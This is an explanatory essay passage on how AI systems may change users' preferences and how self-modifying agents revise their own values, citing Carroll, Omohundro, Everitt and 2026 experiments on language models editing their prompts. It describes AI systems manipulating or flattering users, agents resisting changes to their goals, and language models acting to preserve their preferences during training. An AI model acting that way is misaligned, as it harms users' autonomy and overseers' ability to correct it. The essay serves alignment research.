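A system that follows someone's initial preferences can also change those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An AI assistant that follows his initial preferences will encourage him to write, although he will dislike being a poet once he becomes one. It will keep encouraging him even then, because it acts only on his original ambition.

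### Eight notions of alignment

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for deciding whose judgement counts. The third column gives the best policy over three steps if Bob starts in his original state.

| Notion | Whose judgement counts | What happens to Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | The system influences him | It rewards making people easier to please |
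| Final reward | The person at the end, looking back on everything | The system influences him | It ignores all earlier objections |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | The system does nothing | It can lock preferences in or push people into lives they come to dislike |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have become without the system | The system does nothing | It gives up on helping people develop better preferences than they would have alone, and can still push the poet into an unhappy life |
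| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, but the system must leave the course of their preferences unchanged | The system does nothing | It forbids helpful influence too |
| Myopic reward | The person now, judging only the next step | The system does nothing, but would keep influencing him if he were already a conspiracy theorist | It ignores long-term harm and makes the system less capable |
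| Privileged reward | One version of the person that the designers choose | It depends on their choice | Designers must decide which version is right, and pursuing its goals can still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become | The system does nothing | Doing nothing is often the only policy it allows |

A policy has *unambiguous desirability* (UD) if every version of the person considers it at least as good as doing nothing. Among the policies that meet this condition, ParetoUD picks one that can't be improved for one version of the person without making it worse for another. Bob's original self scores any policy that includes conspiracy theories below doing nothing, so ParetoUD rules those policies out. The system could still suggest a film if both versions of Bob scored that at least as high as doing nothing.

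Ordinary RLHF doesn't fit neatly into one row. Raters look back on a complete answer, which resembles final reward, so a language model can get more reward by persuading or flattering them while they read. If training rewards each answer separately, it is also myopic. A developer could instead learn one user's preferences and then train a model for long conversations with that user, which would be closer to initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way might encourage the unhealthy ways of thinking that a patient endorsed at the start.

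None of the eight notions works in every case, and a better formula may not help. Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she scores a nudge at −100, but once she has energy she scores it at 100, even for times when she will be tired. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but might want it to nudge Diana, and a rule that uses only these numbers can't do both.

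### How far ahead the system plans

Designers could try to prevent unwanted influence by limiting how far ahead a system plans. With a horizon of two steps, influencing Bob is worth 0 under real-time reward and doing nothing is worth 20, so the system does nothing. A shorter horizon can also make some kinds of influence impossible, because a system that plans only five steps ahead can't learn a strategy that takes ten.

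But planning ahead can also discourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets more clicks at first but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that considers only the next click will choose clickbait, while one that plans further ahead will take the loss of trust into account. This was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. Even then, a system that plans up to a fixed end point would choose clickbait at the last step, because it doesn't count the clicks it would lose afterward.

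Planning over a longer horizon can remove one kind of influence on users and introduce another. A video service that plans over months might stop using clickbait but learn to make its users addicted.

Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, influence can become optimal under real-time reward when the horizon is very long. The person has two possible cognitive states, and the system can cause a permanent move from one to the other. If the average reward after the move is higher than the best average without it, then over a long enough horizon the added reward outweighs any initial objection, however strong.

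Without these conditions, the best choice can keep switching as the horizon grows. In another of the paper's examples, influence earns a reward of 1 on every step. The alternative earns almost nothing on the first step, then alternates between 2 and 0. Influence is better over one step, worse over two, better over three, and so on forever. Designers therefore could not find a safe horizon by testing a few.

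### Do deployed systems change what people want?

These results show what a perfectly optimised system would do, and real systems may never find such strategies. Carroll and colleagues cite flattery by language models and clickbait from recommender systems as documented cases of undesirable influence. But both can work by exploiting preferences that people already have. Someone who clicks on a misleading headline may have been curious before seeing it. In 2024, the researchers still considered it an open question whether real recommender systems had learned harmful long-term strategies.

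To show that a system changed someone's preferences, we need to know how those preferences would have developed without it. Carroll and colleagues define influence by this comparison, although they acknowledge that "without the system" can be hard to define. A social media feed has to show something, and even a feed sorted by date affects its readers.

A randomised trial could compare people who use a system with people who use a simpler one. Both groups would need to answer the same questions, because answering them can change people too. One participant in Gebreegziabher and colleagues' study said that the repeated surveys made her more aware of how readily chatbots agree with her, and she became more critical of their praise. The study had no comparison group, so it can't separate the effects of the surveys, the chatbots and time.

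### Weighing earlier selves against later ones

Philosophers have considered similar problems in decisions that people make for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines a young Russian nobleman who plans to give his land to the peasants when he inherits it. Fearing that he will lose his ideals, he signs a document that only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks her to revoke it. When he does ask, years later, his wife is in much the same position as Alice's assistant. If she keeps her promise, she follows his initial preferences, and she might feel that only the young man he used to be could release her from it.

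L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that some choices change people in ways they can't imagine beforehand. Someone who has never had a child can't know how much their later self will value being a parent. Paul suggests they ask instead whether they want to discover who they would become. This question might help the poet, who may not know what a life of writing is like, but it is less useful for Diana, who has exercised before and knows how she will feel.

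Richard Pettigrew proposes a more definite rule in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which is that a person making such a choice should take a weighted average of the utilities of their past, present and future selves. We can test this on Bob's three-step plans by giving his original self a weight of *w* and his conspiracy-theorist self a weight of 1 − *w*. His original self scores constant influence at −300 and doing nothing at 30. His conspiracy-theorist self scores them at 300 and −300.

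If the system does nothing, however, Bob never becomes a conspiracy theorist. The answer can depend on whether we still count the judgement of a self who never exists:

| Weight on original Bob (*w*) | Always influence | Do nothing, counting both selves | Do nothing, counting only the self who exists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100 | −190 | 30 |
| 1/2 | 0 | −135 | 30 |
| 3/4 | −150 | −52.5 | 30 |

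If Bob's original and influenced selves get equal weight, influencing him is the better plan when both selves always count, but doing nothing is better when only actual selves count. Doing nothing is better in both cases only if his original self gets more than about 65% of the weight, although 45% is enough when only actual selves count. Giving every moment of his life equal weight would still favor influence, because under constant influence he keeps his original preferences for only one step in three. Over a longer period, his original self would get even less weight.

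The rule also requires both selves' utilities to be on the same scale. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, each self has a utility function, but its unit is arbitrary. If we multiplied the conspiracy theorist's utilities by ten, his choices would stay the same, but the 45% threshold would rise to 90%. Asking each self how strongly it feels doesn't solve the problem. Carroll and colleagues point out that original Bob could report an objection large enough to stop the influence, and the conspiracy theorist could respond by raising his own reported utilities.

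Even with a common scale, the weights that protect Bob would also leave Diana on the couch. To treat Bob and Diana differently, we would need to give less weight to preferences that came about in the wrong way, and Pettigrew's formula doesn't include a way to identify those preferences.

### Which changes should count?

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that designers should focus on how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop. They propose that these changes should be coherent, grounded in evidence and endorsed on reflection, and that systems should empower people without manipulating them.

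These standards can distinguish Bob, whose new preferences rest on false beliefs, from Diana, who can be right about how exercise makes her feel. The poet's case is harder because his assistant may never tell him anything false. He endorses its encouragement beforehand and regrets it only afterwards, so we still have to decide whether his earlier or later judgment matters.

One practical step is to ask people how they want a system to influence them. DR-MDPs don't represent such wishes directly, because their reward functions score actions and situations but not changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues suggest adding these wishes to the model. Diana might agree to nudges even though she knows she will resent them when she is tired, while Bob would refuse to be shown conspiracy theories. Asking wouldn't help someone whom a system had already influenced, since he might gladly agree to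 more influence.

Kanwal and Tran also distinguish short-term wants from practical goals, long-term commitments and values, which can conflict at the same moment. Alice's request for fast food might come from a craving that conflicts with a plan she still has, or she might have given up the plan. Her assistant could let her cancel the original instruction but wait a day before the change took effect. A craving would probably pass by then, and if she had really given up the plan, she would only have to wait a day.

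## Do values settle when a system revises them itself?

Alice's assistant could wait a day to see whether her new preference lasted. An AI system that can rewrite its own instructions or code faces a similar decision about its own preferences, but it has to use those preferences to decide. According to one well-known argument, a capable system would nearly always choose to keep its goals unchanged.

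### Why an agent would protect its goals

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that an agent will usually resist changes to its goals. He imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to change its utility function so that it enjoys burning them. The agent would be satisfied burning books after the change, but it will resist because it has to decide while it still loves them. The same reasoning applies to most goals, because an agent that stops pursuing a goal usually achieves less of it.

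Tom Everitt and colleagues made the argument precise in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) and showed that it depends on how an agent evaluates its future. Suppose an agent can either keep working, which is worth 0.8 under its present utility function, or adopt a new one that scores every outcome as 1. After the change it would do nothing, which is worth 0 under the present one.

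| How the agent evaluates its future | Keep the present function | Adopt the new one | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever function it will have then | 0.8 | 1 | Adopt |
| By its present function, assuming it would go on working | 0.8 | 0.8 | Either |
| By its present function, predicting that it would stop | 0.8 | 0 | Keep |

The first agent behaves like the systems that follow real-time reward, which benefit from making people easier to please. The second doesn't realise that the change would affect its behaviour, so it might adopt the new function by accident. Only the third protects its goals. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an agent modifies itself only in ways that are harmless according to its current utility function.

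Their proof assumes that a change matters only through what the agent does afterwards. Omohundro describes a case where this is false. An agent might benefit from adding a desire for revenge if other agents can inspect its goals, because its threats would become more credible. An agent could also have preferences about its preferences, like a smoker who wishes they didn't want cigarettes.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. In a 2012 essay, Scott Alexander imagines offering Gandhi money to take a pill that makes him slightly more willing to kill. One pill might seem worth taking, since Gandhi could give the money away and would still be very unlikely to kill anyone. But he would then object a little less to the next pill.

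Suppose an agent can make five changes to itself. Each brings a benefit worth 10, causes some harm, and makes the agent care less about harm.

| Change | Harm by the original values | Weight the agent now gives to harm | Harm as the agent now judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 12 | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.6 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 5 | 40 | 0.2 | 8 |

An agent that considers one change at a time will accept all five, because each time the harm seems smaller than the benefit. By its original values, the five changes together bring a benefit of 50 and a harm of 100. An agent that foresaw the whole sequence would refuse the first change unless it could stop itself from making the rest.

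### When an agent's present goals don't decide

The argument works best for an agent with a single clear goal, such as making as many diamonds as possible. Systems that learn from people are likely to have several values, and some of those will be vague.

Suppose a system values honesty and kindness but has no fixed way of trading one off against the other. It considers adopting a rule that honesty always takes priority. The rule is better by the standard of honesty and worse by the standard of kindness, so the system has a preferential gap between keeping its present values and adopting the rule. Its preferences don't require it to refuse. A series of such changes could leave it with only one of the values it started with.

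The system could prevent this by rejecting any change that is worse according to even one of its values. John and David's vetoes work this way, but they also blocked trades that would have benefited both of them. Whether the system keeps several values or gradually ends up with only one depends on what it does when they conflict.

People often keep several important values throughout their lives. Someone who loses their religion, for example, may still want to help others but change their mind about how. But people live for only a few decades, can't edit their own brains, and are surrounded by others who keep rewarding some behaviour and discouraging the rest. The stability of their values is therefore weak evidence about a system that can revise itself thousands of times without that social pressure.

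A vague value can change without any decision to change it. A medical system that aims to respect patients' wishes might begin by following what they say. It might then follow what it infers from their past choices, and later what it thinks they would say if they were better informed. The written goal would stay the same, so a system that protected only the wording would have no reason to resist the change.

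If a system's values depend on context, whether it accepts a change to those values could depend on how someone describes the change. It might agree to "clarify" its commitment to honesty but refuse to "weaken" it, even if both words describe the same edit.

A system doesn't need perfectly coherent goals to protect them. Greenblatt and colleagues found that some language models acted to preserve their preferences during training, even though models' choices are often inconsistent. But if a system has several vague values, we can't tell from the argument which of them it would protect, or under which interpretation.

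### Accepting one new comparison

Even a system that tries to change its preferences as little as possible may have to choose which to give up. Suppose it prefers A to B and B to C, and therefore A to C. It then accepts, perhaps on its developers' authority, that C is better than A. If it kept both of its original comparisons, its preferences would form a cycle.

| What it keeps | Result |
|---|---|
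| A over B | C, A, B |
| B over C | B, C, A |
| Neither | C over A, with B unranked |

All three results are free of cycles and include the new comparison. The original ordering doesn't determine which one the system should choose. To decide, the system also needs a ranking of the comparisons by how much they matter.

Haret and Wallner (2021), in *An AGM Approach to Revising Preferences*, turn this idea into a formal theory. "AGM" refers to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, who in 1985 published a theory of how to revise beliefs in response to information that contradicts them. In the version for preferences, an agent starts with a strict ranking of some items and explicitly compares only neighbours in that ranking. Its other preferences follow by transitivity. When it receives new information, it revises the ranking as follows:

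1. Accept the new information and keep every old preference that isn't part of a cycle with it.
2. Go through the disputed comparisons between neighbours, starting with the most important, and add each one unless it would complete a cycle.
3. If several comparisons are equally important, add all of them or none.

Haret and Wallner also ask what any reasonable method of revision should do. It should build the new preferences only from the new information and the original comparisons between neighbours, and it should keep whatever isn't in dispute. It should also treat related pieces of information consistently. If *π* is the original ranking, *o₁* and *o₂* are two pieces of information, and ▷ means "revised by", then

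$$\pi \triangleright (o_1 \cup o_2) = (\pi \triangleright o_1) \cup o_2$$

whenever the right-hand side contains no cycle. (Both sides include everything that follows by transitivity.) In other words, if the second piece of information fits the result of the first revision, the agent can simply add it.

They prove that any method that meets these requirements behaves as if it followed some ranking of the comparisons. The proof works much like inferring preferences from choices. To find out which of two comparisons matters more to an agent, we give it information that forces it to drop at least one of them and see which it keeps.

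Like the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the result shows that a ranking exists but not which one is right. A method that treats every comparison as equally important meets the requirements and leaves B unranked in the example. A method that favours comparisons nearer the top also meets them, but gives the order C, A, B. A perfectly coherent reviser could therefore end up with either a preferential gap or a complete ordering.

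### The order of revisions

The consistency requirement has an exception when the second piece of information rules out combinations of old comparisons that the first allowed. Haret and Wallner call this a lack of *coordination*. In such cases, the order of revisions can matter.

Suppose an agent ranks four items A, B, C, D. If it has to give something up, it drops C over D first, then B over C, and A over B last. It learns that D is better than A and that C is better than A. If we apply the procedure at each step, with the same priorities throughout, we get these results:

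| What it accepts | After the first step | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|
| D over A, then C over A | D, A, B, C | D, C, A, B |
| C over A, then D over A | C, A, B, D | C, D, A, B |
| Both at once | – | C, D, A, B |

The agent receives the same information each time but can end up ranking C and D either way. In the first row, it initially keeps its preferences for A over B and B over C, so putting D above A also puts D above C. At the second step, it drops its preference for B over C, which was its only reason for putting D above C. But the procedure keeps D above C because that preference is no longer in dispute.

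An agent that remembered its original comparisons could notice this and put C back above D. Remembering the past would help here, just as it helps agents with preferential gaps avoid losses. But an agent may also revise its priorities between steps. The theory sets no limits on how it does so, and the agent would need yet another standard to decide which priorities to revise. (Order can also matter when developers do the revising, as it sometimes did for the agents in the maze experiments.)

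### When the agent's picture of the world changes

So far, the items have stayed the same while their ranking changed. Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) considers what happens when the items disappear. An agent's utility function refers to things in its model of the world. If the agent replaces that model with a better one, the function may no longer determine what is valuable. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

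For example, suppose an agent values every diamond at 10. It then learns to distinguish mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, and finds that half of the diamonds in every collection it has ever valued were grown. Several new sets of values would agree with all its past valuations:

| Value of mined, grown | Average in the old collections | Value of a collection of 100 grown diamonds |
|---|---|---|
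| 10, 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 0 | 10 | 0 |
| 0, 20 | 10 | 2,000 |

The same ambiguity arose in the café that serves soup or curry, but the diner knew which meal they preferred and only the observer was uncertain. The agent never distinguished the two kinds of diamond, so it may have no preference to discover.

De Blanc suggests finding a translation between the two models that makes their predictions match as closely as possible. The agent would then value each state in the new model at the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. In this example, both kinds of diamond correspond to "diamond" in the old model, so each is worth 10. This is a sensible default, but it assumes the new distinction doesn't matter. People sometimes decide that such a distinction matters, for instance when they learn that forced labourers mined some of the diamonds.

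Matching predictions can also leave more than one possible translation. Suppose an agent values an original painting at 10 and a perfect copy at 0. If the two look the same and react to everything in the same way, a translation that swaps them will match the predictions as well as one that doesn't.

A better model of the world usually helps an agent achieve its present goals, so refusing to improve its model would be a poor way to avoid ontological crises. For example, an agent that wants diamonds has a reason to learn chemistry, even though doing so may force it to reconsider what a diamond is. An agent that protects its goals may therefore still have to reinterpret them.

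### Would ideal reflection give one answer?

One response is to consider where the revisions would eventually lead. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI system should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished to be, and had developed further together. We could describe an AI system's own values in the same way, as whatever it would endorse after ideal reflection.

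Yudkowsky recognized that this process might not always give one answer, because people's extrapolated wishes could spread over many possible outcomes or conflict with each other. He wanted the system to act only where those wishes agreed.

Joe Carlsmith objects in *On the Limits of Idealized Values* (2021) that there are many ways to idealise someone. The person could read the same books in a different order, reflect alone or with others, or become wiser through changes to different traits. Several reasonable procedures might produce versions of the person who disagree. Choosing between the procedures requires values, and the only ones available are those the person hoped to improve. Asking the idealised versions doesn't settle the choice, because each might endorse the procedure that produced it. Carlsmith concludes that people can't always discover what they value by asking what an ideal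 self would say, and sometimes have to decide for themselves.

A simple model shows how the order of arguments could change where someone's values settle. Suppose someone gives animal welfare a weight between 0 and 1. They find two positions comfortable, 0.1 and 0.9, and each period of reflection moves them halfway to the nearer one. They start at 0.45 and hear two arguments, one that raises the weight by 0.1 and one that lowers it by 0.1.

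| Order of arguments | After the first argument | After reflecting | After the second argument | Where further reflection leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise, then lower | 0.55 | 0.725 | 0.625 | 0.9 |
| Lower, then raise | 0.35 | 0.225 | 0.325 | 0.1 |

Both people have heard the same arguments and reflected in the same way. If they met, they would still disagree, and neither would have made an identifiable mistake.

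### The case for convergence

Real reflection may lead everyone to one position instead of two. If each period of reflection moved everyone halfway to 0.6, people who started at 0.2 and 0.8 would be at 0.4 and 0.7 after one period and 0.5 and 0.65 after two. The difference between them would halve each time. Stefan Banach's fixed-point theorem shows that if every revision shrinks the distance between any two sets of values by at least a fixed proportion, then under mild conditions every starting point leads to the same endpoint.

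There are some reasons to expect such shrinking. Many disagreements about what to do depend on factual mistakes, which reflection with better information should correct. Bob would probably lose interest in conspiracy theories if he learned why they were false. If, as some philosophers think, careful reasoners tend to discover moral truths, then different starting points could lead to the same conclusions, as they do in mathematics. Pressure to avoid needless losses also pushes agents towards consistent trade-offs, though it doesn't favour one consistent set over another.

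The main difficulty for convergence is that an agent could learn moral truths without changing its goals. Omohundro's book lover could become convinced that feeding people matters more morally than collecting books and still judge every change to its goals by how many books it would lose. By the argument for goal preservation, it would then have reason to keep its goal of collecting books. Moral knowledge would make different agents' goals converge only if the agents already cared about acting on it.

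Partial convergence may be enough for many decisions. A system could work out several plausible endpoints and rely only on the comparisons they share. In the earlier example, the system could end up with the ranking C, A, B or the ranking B, C, A. Both put C above A and differ only in where they place B, so what they share is the third result, in which B is unranked. The system could act on the preference for C over A and ask for guidance about B.

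### Language models that rewrite their own instructions

These arguments concern agents with clearly defined goals and a method for revising them. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) studied what language models do when they can edit their own *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. The six models, released between 2024 and late 2025, each started with an empty prompt. A model could draft a new version, test it in conversations with a copy of itself, and then adopt or reject it. It could declare itself finished at any point.

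The task had three versions. The model was given no goal in one, told to make itself happier in another, and told to make itself better in the third. Each model did each version three times, for a total of 54 runs, each normally limited to 20 revisions.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop, out of 9 | Share of drafts it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% |
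| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% |

Whether models stopped also depended on the task. They stopped in 15 of 18 runs with no goal, 9 of 18 when trying to become happier, and 7 of 18 when trying to become better. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue past the limit, and it was still making changes at the 101st version.

A model can stop revising its values before they have settled. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped after a single revision in three of its nine runs, which shows that it was satisfied but not that a longer process would have produced the same values. The models that kept going failed to settle in different ways. In one run, Gemini-3 Pro called itself the Weaver, then became the Gardener on the grounds that a tapestry can't grow, then took a new identity based on resonance because a gardener has too much responsibility. It gave a reason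 for rejecting each identity but kept returning to ones it had already rejected. The Weaver appeared three times in that run, and the Gardener or a similar figure appeared four times.

The models differed less in the values they wrote down than in their stopping behaviour. Stroganov had a language model pick out the values in the first and last prompt of every run. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in at least five of the nine runs for every model. Helpfulness did too for every model except GPT-4o, which mentioned it in four. No model adopted deception or the pursuit of power as a value.

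This is some evidence for convergence, but the shared values were present from the first revision, so they didn't emerge through reflection. In a separate test, the five models still available described their values without any self-editing. Each model's final prompts matched its own description better than they matched the other models' descriptions. So the models seem mostly to have written down values they already had, and similar training could explain why those values overlap.

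The models also didn't keep every value they wrote down. A keyword search of all the prompts covered four groups of terms, for honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. In 22 of the 54 runs, at least one group appeared in an earlier version and then disappeared. A missing keyword doesn't always mean a missing value. One Claude Sonnet 4.5 run ended with a prompt of just eight words: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The model may still have been trying to be helpful.

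The main limitation is that only the prompts changed. The models' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, stayed the same as the models wrote and judged every draft. When an agent changes its weights, the agent that judges the next change may have different values, as in the example of the five changes. These models could not drift in that way, so the experiment was an easy test of stability.

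The prompts also may not reflect how the models behaved. Stroganov had models answer their own test questions under successive versions of their prompts and then judge the answers without knowing which version had produced which. GPT-4o did not reliably prefer either answer in any of the 20 comparisons from its attempts to improve itself. Its answers stayed much the same even though its prompts kept changing. In the trading experiment, by contrast, the model continued to endorse its charter but usually chose profit.

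### Editing values while working on a task

The models in that study had no outside measure of success, but the agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) revised their values while trying to score well at programming. The agents ran on Claude Opus 5 and repeatedly improved a program for a contest problem that involved drawing a polygon under certain constraints. Each began with a short statement of values, such as "openness" (prefer bold changes) or "conservation" (reuse proven methods).

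In some runs the statement stayed fixed, and in others the agent could edit it in each of 15 sessions. The table shows average final scores for the ten runs in each condition.

| Starting values | Fixed | Agent could edit them |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 571,927 | 557,242 |
| Conservation | 511,544 | 536,851 |
| None | 550,220 | 552,375 |

When agents could edit their starting statements, the gap between the highest and lowest average scores across all six statements, including a placebo, shrank to about a third of its original size. Agents that started with openness scored significantly worse when they could edit it, and agents that started with conservation scored significantly better. Both groups moved toward the score of agents that started with no values.

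Liang and colleagues measured how well the programs performed, and agents with quite different values can get similar scores, so the results don't show that the agents' values converged. In a preliminary reading of the edited statements, they found that most had grown to several times their original length and become very specific to the task. The agents may have replaced a general disposition with notes on what worked for this problem. If so, the original values would affect the score less, whether or not the agents had come to agree about anything else. As with Stroganov's models, the agents edited text and their weights stayed the same.

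### Measuring drift from the starting point

Researchers testing whether values settle could easily miss a problem if they compare each version of a system only with the one before. The agent that accepted five changes, for example, never took a step that looked bad at the time. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) instead measure how far a system has moved from its initial version. They had a small language model, Qwen3-8B, repeatedly revise its answers to 189 problems in coding, mathematics and factual knowledge, and stopped it if it drifted too far.

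Their measure, the *Goal Drift Index*, is a weighted average of four differences between a model's current answers and its first ones:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

The second term compares the overall spread of answers, and the others compare individual answers. The index averaged 0.335, below its limit of 0.44. It rose at first, then levelled off after three to five rounds.

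Despite its name, the index measures changes in answers. If a model corrects a wrong solution, the index goes up even though its goal was always to solve the problem. A model could also change its goals without changing its answers to these problems.

A system could also keep changing while its index stays level, by moving between answers that are all equally far from the first. Gemini-3 Pro's recurring identities could produce this pattern. To detect it, researchers would also need to compare each version with the one before. Sahoo and colleagues give contradictory figures for how often the revisions settled, 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

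Measuring drift from the starting point also assumes that point was correct. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss a problem that was there from the beginning. If a system started with bad values and began correcting them, the index could count the improvement as drift and stop the system before it finished.
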